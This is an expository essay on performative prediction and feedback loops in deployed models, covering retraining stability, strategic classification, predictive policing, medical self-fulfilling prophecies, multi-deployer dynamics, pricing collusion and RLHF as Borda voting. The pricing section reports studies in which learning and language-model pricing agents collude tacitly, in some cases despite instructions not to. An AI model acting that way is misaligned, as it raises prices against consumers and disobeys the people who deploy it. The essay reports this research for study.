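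$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on case $z$. The model appears twice in this formula, once in producing the data and once in making predictions about them. Ordinary retraining takes only the second role into account. It treats the data that the current model produced as fixed, and the next model is whichever one has the lowest average loss on those data.

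A stable point is a model that doesn't change when it is retrained on the data its own deployment produces. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a deployer can check for stability by retraining a single model, but checking for the optimum requires knowing what data every other model would produce too.

### When retraining settles

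Suppose a website predicts the average price of a used bicycle, and sellers look at the prediction before setting their prices. Without a prediction, the average price would be 10. With one, it is 10 plus $s$ times the most recent prediction.

If $s = 0.5$, the first model predicts 10, which moves the average to 15. The retrained model predicts 15, which moves the average to 17.5, and another round of retraining moves it to 18.75. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20, where the prediction is correct because $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. If $s = 1.2$, the predictions go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. The equation $\theta = 10 + 1.2\,\theta$ still has a solution, −50, but each round of retraining moves the prediction further from it.

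Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this with three quantities.

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
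- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

If two models differ by a distance $r$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon r$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$. A loss with curvature of at least $\gamma$ then needs a move of no more than $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$ to bring the slope back to zero. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this number is below 1, or equivalently if

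$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. In the bicycle example, with half the squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $s$, so the limit is 1.

Convergence can fail even at the limit. When $s = -1$, a high prediction drives the average down, and the predictions alternate between 10 and 0 forever. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter which models came before it. This may not hold if people remember last year's model.

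### When the stable point is not the best model

At $s = 0.5$, the stable prediction of 20 is also the optimum, but the two can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a school with two equal groups of pupils. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other would pass if the model predicted a 50% chance of passing for everyone. Teachers respond to predictions, so for every 10 points a group's prediction is above or below 50%, its real pass rate rises or falls by 2 points.

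The stable model predicts pass rates of 75% and 25%, and those become the real rates. Its average squared error is 0.188. The optimum predicts 83% and 17%, while the real rates are 77% and 23%, and its error is 0.183. Its error is slightly lower because its exaggerated predictions push pass rates away from 50%, which makes pupils' results easier to predict. They also lower the weaker group's pass rate, but the loss function doesn't include that harm.

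Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The gap is therefore small when the feedback is weak, but it can be large when the feedback is strong. Suppose that in the bicycle example $s = 1.2$ and predictions are limited to between 0 and 100. Retraining raises the prediction to 100 and keeps it there, because that is the closest allowed value to the resulting average of 130. This stable point has an error of 30, the largest of any allowed model. A model that always predicted 0 would produce an average of 10 and an error of only 10.

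### What the 2026 results relax

Where retraining fails to find a stable point, other procedures are unlikely to find one quickly in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists know no fast algorithm for that problem and doubt that one exists. The result holds even for a squared loss and a linear response. It concerns models with many parameters, so it doesn't conflict with solving the bicycle example by hand.

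Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by changing what counts as a solution. Their deployer retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch, then picks a past model at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. After $T$ rounds with a strongly convex loss, any single model's improvement over the mixture is at most proportional to $(\ln T + 1)/T$.

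The proof drops the limit on sensitivity, so the data may jump when the model changes slightly. Jumps are common in practice because organisations act on cutoffs, as when a school offers help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some number. Farina and Perdomo also cover losses that are convex but not strongly convex, for which the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

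In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past outcomes gives predictions of 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, which approach ½, which is also the optimum.

The new guarantee still covers only stability. In the capped bicycle example, training on all past data also ends at 100, but more slowly.

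### People adapt to a scoring rule

One reason the data change is that people learn what a model rewards. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could choose pupils by the number of books in their homes, but then parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

The model is a game in which the school publishes its rule first and each family then decides whether to change its input, at a known cost. Admission is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a family that would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting in. It will change its input to get in if that costs less than 2. The school's score depends on whether it classifies families correctly by their original inputs.

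Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, since 40 would cost 2, the full value of admission. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, everyone with 61 or more gets in. If it anticipates this and sets the cutoff at 139, a family with 100 books buys 39 more and a family with 99 stays out, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted. But families with 100 to 138 books have to pay for books they don't need, and the school's perfect accuracy doesn't measure that expense.

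Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find nearly optimal rules when costs have a simple form, like the price of books. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Their model also assumes that changing the input doesn't change the person's true class. That is reasonable when someone buys books and doesn't read them, but not when a pupil studies for an entrance exam.

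A deployer who doesn't know how hard it is for people to change their features can retrain the model and see how they respond. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with credit data in which applicants could change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) ran a similar simulation and interpreted the stable model as relying less on the features applicants can manipulate. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimate of how hard features were to change was partly wrong. All three studies simulated people's responses, so they cannot show how much real applicants or spammers adapt.

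### Data only from where the model sends attention

A model can also change its data by affecting which cases get recorded, even if nobody's behaviour changes. For example, a bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this problem with the retraining theory above. The best-known case is predictive policing, which *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models with an urn of coloured balls.

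In a simplified example, a police force has one officer to patrol two areas. Coloured balls, with one colour for each area, represent the crime records that decide where the officer goes. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

Even if the two areas have the same crime rate, the records don't end up showing this. The long-run split depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

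"Eventually" can mean a very long time, though. If we ignore chance, the first area's count grows as the 10/11 power of the second area's count. If the counts start equal, the second area's count would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold before that area got ten times as many patrols as the first. The gap widens faster when crime rates differ more. It also widens faster when old records are discarded, because the starting counts then matter less.

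Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use and past police records from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed per round. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. If patrols had been split between them in proportion to estimated drug use, the first area would have been patrolled 56.7% of the time. After 1,000 simulated days, the urn assigned patrols there 100% of the time.

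That simulation used only crimes that officers found themselves. Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave both kinds of record equal weight, the error shrank but didn't disappear. With the Oakland rates, their formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. This result is much less alarming, but it assumes residents report crime at its true rate in both areas. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

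Their correction discards records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the force drops 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other. The remaining records are then proportional to the true crime rates. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police used at the time, the corrected predictions were close to the right ratio on average, but very noisy. The correction can't fix records that are wrong for other reasons, such as officers looking harder for crime in one area than in another.

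### Acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Deployers usually want a medical or educational prediction to change what happens, which makes accuracy after release hard to interpret. Suppose the hospital alert model from the earlier sections puts 100 patients in a high-risk group, of whom 40% would deteriorate without extra care, and 100 in a low-risk group, of whom 10% would. Its AUROC is 0.70. Nurses then act on the alerts, and only 10% of the high-risk group deteriorate. The model helped prevent 30 cases, but both groups now have the same rate, so its AUROC falls to 0.50, no better than guessing.

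The opposite can happen too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict who will live another six months and treats only those with a good outlook. The model correctly predicts a worse outlook for patients with fast-growing tumours. However, these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited.

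Suppose that with treatment, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast ones survive six months. Without treatment, 60 with slow tumours and 20 with fast ones survive. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. These numbers are invented, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found AUROC increases of more than 0.1 alongside harm in simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects.

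Whether a rise in AUROC is good therefore depends on whom the deployer treats now and whom it treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possible cases when there are two groups of patients and the old policy was to treat everyone or no one.

| New policy | Old policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
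| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies only if nothing else changed, including the mix of patients, which is rarely true over several months in a hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the benefits of using a model might help explain low scores like those of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. We can't tell from the Michigan figures alone whether this happened there, because that would take a comparison with similar patients whose doctors didn't have the model.

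Checking calibration does show that something has changed. The alert model still predicts 40% for a group in which 10% deteriorate, and the radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But a calibration check can't show whether a model helped or harmed patients without further information. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect. In their setting, a model that stays well calibrated is therefore useless for treatment decisions.

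Retraining on the new data can then undo the benefit. In that data, high-risk patients deteriorate only 10% of the time, so the retrained alert model stops flagging them. Nurses stop giving them extra care, the rate returns to 40%, and the next version flags them again, which continues the 0, 1, 0, 1 cycle.

Farina and Perdomo's method would stop the cycle but not restore the benefit. If the model flags the group whenever its estimated risk is above 20%, training on all past data leads to alerts about two-thirds of the time and an average deterioration rate of 20%, twice the rate under constant alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen with and without treatment, which addresses the actual problem. To test whether a model helps, they recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing patients' outcomes.

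A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient because they expect him to die, and he does, he might have died even with treatment. But no one can tell from his death whether the doctors were right, and it will still count as a correct prediction in the next training set.

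### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

The runaway cases above come from theory and simulation. A sceptic could reasonably say that most models influence their data too little for any of this to matter. In the bicycle example with $s = 0.05$, the predictions go 10, 10.5, 10.525 and settle at about 10.53. One round of retraining removes 95% of the error, so a deployer could ignore the feedback.

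The best field evidence partly supports the sceptic. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a house's value on the property website Zillow. They used updates to the algorithm as a natural experiment, since an update changes the estimate without changing the house. Listings and sales responded significantly to the estimate, and Zillow quickly updated its estimates for the same house and comparable ones after a listing or sale, so the loop exists in a real market. But when Fu and colleagues simulated disturbances, they soon died out, as they would in the bicycle example with $s$ below 1.

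This is good evidence about house prices, but it doesn't carry over easily to policing or medicine. A house buyer can visit the house and compare it with others, whereas a police force that never patrols an area has fewer ways to find a mistake. A small average effect can also hide larger effects. According to *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, the estimates tend to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, so sellers in poor neighbourhoods have more errors to respond to.

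The effect also grows faster as the feedback gets stronger. The stable prediction in the bicycle example is $10/(1-s)$, which is 20 at $s = 0.5$, 100 at $s = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $s = 0.99$. An error of a few hundredths in estimating $s$ therefore matters little when $s$ is near 0 but is very serious when $s$ is near 1.

The sceptic's argument is awkward for models that guide treatment or support, because they are deployed to have large effects. If a hospital can show that its alert model has almost no effect on the data, the alerts are probably not preventing much deterioration either. A deployer whose model does have large effects needs to know their direction.

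Many deployers don't collect the records that would show whether a model has changed the data it meets. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which students would drop out. The department maintained that the predictions could lead to interventions that kept students in school. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. If a student who was predicted to drop out graduated, nobody can tell from the records whether the model was wrong or the school had helped.

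## How several learning systems make one another's data unstable

A deployer that correctly measures its own feedback can still mispredict what will happen, because other deployers may be learning from the same people. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the one-deployer theory by letting each deployer's data depend on every deployed model. In one of its examples, several map apps forecast travel times and drivers choose their roads after seeing the forecasts, so the apps jointly influence the traffic that each is trying to predict.

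### Two websites in one bicycle market

In the used-bicycle example, suppose sellers now look at every available prediction, and the average price is 10 plus 0.6 times the sum of all predictions. With one website, retraining settles at 25, because $10 + 0.6 \times 25 = 25$. Then a second website opens with a copy of the first one's model. Two predictions of 25 push the average up to 40. Both sites retrain and predict 40, which moves the average to 58. The next retraining moves it to 79.6, and it keeps rising each round without limit. Two equal predictions of $\theta$ produce an average of $10 + 1.2\,\theta$, so each round now multiplies the previous change by 1.2 instead of 0.6.

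The first site could have measured its own influence at exactly 0.6 and concluded, correctly at the time, that retraining was safe. Refusing to retrain wouldn't solve the problem either. If the first site keeps predicting 25, the second site's prediction settles at 62.5, which is then the true average, so the first site's prediction is too low by 37.5.

Weak influence is also less reassuring with several deployers than with one. A single site with an influence strength of 0.05 could ignore the feedback, but ten such sites raise the average price to 20, and nineteen raise it to 200. With twenty, the average price rises by 10 every round indefinitely.

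Narang and colleagues give a general condition for convergence. Let $\varepsilon_i$ limit how far deployer $i$'s data move when any of the models change, and let $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ be the smoothness and strong convexity of its loss, as in the one-deployer theory. Retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium if

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\varepsilon_i \beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2} < 1.$$

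In the bicycle market, $\rho$ is 0.6 with one site and 1.2 with two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If sellers followed one site and did the opposite of what the other predicted, $\rho$ would still be 1.2, but the two effects would cancel and both sites would settle on 10 within two rounds.

### Stable equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

In a stable equilibrium, every deployer's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no deployer could do better by changing its model, even counting how the data would respond. Narang and colleagues write the effect of a small change in deployer $i$'s model on its own loss as $P_i + Q_i$, where $P_i$ is the effect with the data held fixed and $Q_i$ is the effect of the data's response. Unless a model is at the edge of its allowed range, a stable equilibrium requires $P_i = 0$ for every deployer,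 while a Nash equilibrium requires $P_i + Q_i = 0$.

A stable equilibrium can differ greatly from a Nash equilibrium when models set prices. Suppose each of two ride-hailing platforms receives 90 requests, minus 2 for every unit of its own price, plus 1 for every unit of its rival's price, and the city caps prices at 50. A platform that retrains on last week's requests and treats them as fixed will conclude that a higher price always earns more. Both platforms therefore charge 50, and each gets 40 requests and earns 2,000. This equilibrium is stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because a platform that cut its price to 35 while the other stayed at 50 would earn 2,450. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 30 and each earns 1,800.

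So the platforms earn more by ignoring their own influence, and passengers pay 50 instead of 30. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium compare in general for everyone involved. Nash equilibria are also harder to find, because deployers have to learn how the data respond to what they deploy, and the available methods work only under conditions that Narang and colleagues acknowledge are quite restrictive.

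### From stability to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied deployers that take a small step towards a better model each round instead of retraining fully. They all predict the same outcome, like hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades move. In the paper's model, higher predictions lower the outcome. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, and the collective influence $L$ is the sum of the deployers' influences on the outcome.

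With $L$ fixed, small enough learning rates bring every deployer to the stable point, which in this setting also minimises their total loss. But for any fixed learning rate, a large enough $L$ makes the system chaotic, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting models in which any two follow paths that forever come arbitrarily close and then separate again. $L$ grows with every new entrant, so the system can become chaotic when enough deployers join, even if each uses a small learning rate.

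Their simulation shows how this happens. Each model splits a total weight of 1 between two features, and $p$ is the weight on the first. The stable value is 0.7, and each round changes $p$ by the rule

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{a(p_t - 0.7)}}, \qquad a = 20\,\eta\,(1+L).$$

The rule raises $p$ when it is below 0.7 and lowers it when it is above. The slope of the rule at 0.7 is $1 - 0.21a$, so when $a$ exceeds about 9.5, a correction near 0.7 overshoots by more than the error it corrects. Piliouras and Yu used $\eta = 0.05$ and $L = 14$, so $a$ was 15. Starting from 0.2, $p$ goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles. At the same learning rate, 0.7 would have been stable for any $L$ below about 8.5.

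Smaller steps prevent this kind of overshooting, although no deployer knows how many others will enter. Smaller steps don't help in the bicycle market, because the feedback there is self-reinforcing. Two sites that move only a tenth of the way to the latest average each round still drive the price up forever, but more slowly.

The proof of chaos covers only deployers that all start from the same model and use the same learning rate, and so behave like one deployer with their combined influence. Firms in real markets use different data and methods, and the theorem doesn't establish how much variety would be enough to prevent chaos.

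### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Farina and Perdomo's method of mixing past models also works for several deployers, without the condition on $\rho$. Each deployer must use a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A mixture that picks each past round with equal probability then becomes stable for every deployer, regardless of how many there are or how strongly they influence the data. Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for data that depend on the whole history of models, which covers cases where people remember last year's model.

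This advances the earlier theory, but the guarantee applies only to an average over rounds, so individual rounds can still vary widely. Deployers who wanted to keep using the mixture would also all have to pick models from the same past round, because the guarantee covers only combinations that occurred together. The stable result may still be a bad one, as it was for the single bicycle site with capped predictions.

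Another problem is that deployers retrain on samples, so they never see the exact distribution. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how to put confidence intervals around the models that repeated retraining produces, carrying each round's uncertainty into the next. Its result for stable equilibria still requires $\rho < 1$, so it wouldn't apply to the two bicycle sites.

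### The self-undermining argument

Trivedi and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from the same structure. They say that a problem has endogenous non-stationarity if deploying a policy $\pi$ changes how the world moves from one state to the next, or what reward it gives, because other parties respond. This is a model-caused shift for systems that act repeatedly. The resulting loss of performance is the train-test-deploy gap,

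$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the total reward the policy can expect, first on historical data and then on the data that responses to it produce.

Suppose one of the ride-hailing platforms has records only from weeks when its rival charged 50. From those records, it estimates that a price of 35 would earn 2,450. It cuts its price to 35, and the rival responds by charging 31.25, the rival's most profitable price. The platform now earns about 1,794, which is 656 less than it estimated and also less than it earned before the cut.

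People, institutions and other algorithms respond to an algorithm at very different speeds. Another algorithm may retrain within days, while an institution can take months or years to change its rules. Trivedi and colleagues cite a study in which autocomplete suggestions reduced the variety of words that writers used, which would leave the next version with more uniform text to learn from. When a company starts screening job applications by algorithm, applicants may rewrite their CVs and recruiters may change their criteria. Trivedi and colleagues also cite an analysis of electricity grids in which many automated devices responded to the same price signal at once, then withdrew together when the price spiked.

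Their boldest claim is that exploiting past regularities undermines itself: the harder a system exploits them, the faster other parties adapt and make them obsolete. They support it with a short proof. If $\theta$ describes the policy and $\pi_j$ is the policy of another party $j$, then

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \theta} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}.$$

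The first term is the gain if nobody else reacts, and the sum is the effect of other parties' reactions. If those reactions hurt the deployer more than the gain helps, a policy that looks better on old data does worse in use.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The proof assumes that other parties' reactions hurt the deployer. It also measures how aggressive the exploitation is by how strongly others react to it, so it can't show that a more capable system provokes stronger reactions. Whether it does remains an empirical question, and is the part of the claim that matters most for advanced AI.

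Stock markets provide some evidence that learning systems can make one another's data unstable. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Lopez-Lira and Tang, two of its co-authors, that GPT-4 could predict stock returns from company news, but that returns became less predictable as the use of language models spread. This decline is what we would expect, but other things about markets changed over the same period, and traders have competed away profitable patterns since long before language models existed.

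Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very good model could not predict people's reactions, because a large deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, people react to predictions about themselves, and there are too many possible joint reactions to model. The second reason is weaker than they suggest, because with one bicycle site, the prediction of 25 is still correct after sellers react to it. Whether a prediction stays correct depends on how strong the reactions are and how many other systems are learning, so it has to be measured.

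Reactions can also help the deployer. Suppose both ride-hailing platforms charge 30 and one raises its price to 40. Judged on past data, the increase looks like a mistake because it would reduce that platform's earnings from 1,800 to 1,600. But if the rival also raises its price to 40, both platforms earn 2,000 and passengers pay more. In the earlier example, the rival's reaction undermined the price cut to 35, but the cut was good for passengers.

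### Pricing algorithms

High prices can last if each seller expects that undercutting will start a price war. A platform that cuts its price from 50 to 35 gains 450 in the first week. If the price war ends with both platforms charging 30, the platform loses 200 in every later week, and after three of those weeks its losses exceed its gain. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases where learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude.

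In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple algorithms would learn to collude by having Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Such a program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut with low prices for a while and then return to high ones.

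The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. After stations adopted pricing software, their profit margins rose only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only once both had adopted the software. Better demand forecasting is a hard way to explain this pattern, because it should also help stations without competitors. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from changes in their pricing, and couldn't inspect the algorithms to see what the software had learned.

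Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave language models control of prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, without needing thousands of rounds of trial and error. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. This is a problem for regulators, since a firm could unintentionally get collusive prices from an innocent-looking prompt. Fish and colleagues identified concern about price wars as one contributing factor, and found similar results in auctions.

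*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested language-model agents in markets where firms choose how much of several goods to produce, and the agents divided the market between them. Forbidding collusion may not prevent it. Chen and colleagues report that Riemer and colleagues found that reasoning models colluded tacitly in pricing games even when instructed otherwise.

Apart from the petrol stations, all of this evidence comes from simulations, whose results depend on how the researchers set up the market. Trivedi and colleagues cite a study of automated bidders in which first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, were more prone to collusion than other formats. This suggests that changing a market's rules can reduce collusion even if nobody can change the algorithms.

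### Agents that trade for people

In several 2026 experiments, language-model agents traded on people's behalf. In one of these, Hitzig and colleagues' Project Swap, agents exchanged books for 201 people. Participants averaged 0.55 on a scale based on their own rankings of the books, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise representation of what people wanted accounted for 85% of the shortfall, so perfect bargaining would have closed only a small part of the gap.

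Project Deal, by Troy and colleagues, compared agents running on different versions of Anthropic's Claude. An agent running on the smaller model, Haiku, sold a bicycle for $38, while one running on the larger model, Opus, sold the same bicycle for $65. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The bicycle is only one example, but the ratings suggest that people with a weaker agent may not notice that they are getting worse deals.

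Chen and colleagues, who report both projects, also ran a simulation whose design they registered in advance. It models a market for contracts on whether datasets will be released. A sponsor with a fixed budget pays for a monitor to gather evidence, for liquidity (so that traders can always find someone to trade with), and for reviews of how contracts should settle. Strong agents, weak agents and slow traders then trade up to 60 contracts for 12 days. In 40 simulated worlds, paying the monitor for each report instead of for new evidence led it to repeat old reports, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

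The payment rule also affected how much more people earned with a better agent. In six more worlds, Claude models read the news for the traders. When the monitor was paid for new evidence, people represented by the larger model, Sonnet, earned 12.5 more per episode than those represented by Haiku. When the monitor was paid per report, the gap was 2.9, with a margin of 3.9, so there may have been no difference. The result of testing the two models under either rule would therefore have depended on the market as well as the models.

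Testing one component of the market at a time was just as misleading. Making liquidity ideal raised the market's overall score by 0.37 when Chen and colleagues did it before other improvements, but by nothing when they did it last. Better information raised the score by 0.09 when it came first and by 0.33 when it came last. These exact numbers come from an invented market, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have tested a real one. It counts in the study's favour that they published a failed prediction. They had expected that tuning evidence-gathering and review together would help more as evidence became more useful for settling contracts, but it didn't.

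### Many deployers, one model

Deployers that all use the same model can also fail together, even if they don't react to one another. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers. If each employer has its own model that wrongly rejects 10% of them, and the models' mistakes are independent, only about one person is rejected by all five. If the employers switch to a shared model that wrongly rejects 6%, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but all five reject the same 6,000 people.

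Separate models built from similar data also share some mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller than this. The direction agrees with Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) theoretical result, summarised by Chen and colleagues, that the overall quality of decisions can fall when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) made the related point that sharing components can also make outcomes more alike across deployments, even when the models are not identical. This matters for language models because many products run on the same few models.

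Sharing a model has advantages too. If somebody finds an error, one correction can fix it for every deployer, and a shared model may be better than anything a small employer could build. But sharing makes second opinions less useful. If two banks use the same model and both reject an applicant, the second rejection only weakly confirms the first. Chen and colleagues recommend counting copies of one agent that agree as a single source.

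Held-out tests can't reveal the problem, because each employer measures only its own error rate. All five would see that rate fall from 10% to 6%. To find the 6,000 people, they would have to compare records of whom they rejected, which competing employers rarely share.

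## What happens when the people affected want different things

Most of the failures discussed so far come from changing data. When the people affected disagree, choosing a loss function also means choosing whose wishes count. Developers often do this without noticing, because they pick a standard loss for technical reasons.

### How a reward model settles a disagreement

Developers train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two answers to the same question, a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

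Suppose 60% of raters value answer A 1 unit more than answer B, and the other 40% value B 5 units more than A. If each rater's less preferred answer counts as 0, A's average value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. But raters report only which answer they prefer, not by how much, so the data show just that A wins 60% of comparisons.

The usual reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that the chance of choosing A depends on the difference between two scores:

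$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The best fit makes this equal to 0.6, so $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A gets the higher score, although B's average value is more than three times as high. The scores would be the same if the minority preferred B by 500 units. With the original numbers, A gets the higher score whenever more than half of raters prefer it, but it has the higher average value only when more than five-sixths do.

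Further training can widen this small gap until the assistant almost always gives the higher-scoring answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that ideally this training makes each answer's new probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $k$ is the strength of the training. If the assistant originally gave A and B equally often, it gives A 60% of the time at $k = 1$ and 98% of the time at $k = 10$, so the 40% who wanted B almost never see it.

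The example assumes that raters always pick the answer they prefer. Real raters are less consistent, which helps a little because how often they pick an answer partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, those who prefer A by 1 pick it 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by 5 pick B 99% of the time. A then wins only 44% of the comparisons, so B gets the higher score. But if everyone's values double, A wins 53% and comes out ahead again. Raters' choices show how much they care only when the difference in value is small enough that they sometimes pick the answer they like less.

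### Training as a vote

With more than two answers, the training works like a known voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \succ y').$$

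The proof starts from the best fit, where changing any single score no longer reduces the loss. This happens exactly when each answer's predicted win rate matches its real one. The predicted win rate always rises with the score, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by real win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the match between predicted and real win rates to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on tournament results. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer.

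The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It also depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 15% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A. A has a Borda count of 0.60 and B has 0.575, so A wins. Adding a paraphrase of C that raters can't tell from the original leaves A at 0.60 but raises B to 0.63, so B wins even though no rater has changed their mind. B gains because more raters prefer B to C than prefer A to C, and the comparison with C now counts twice.

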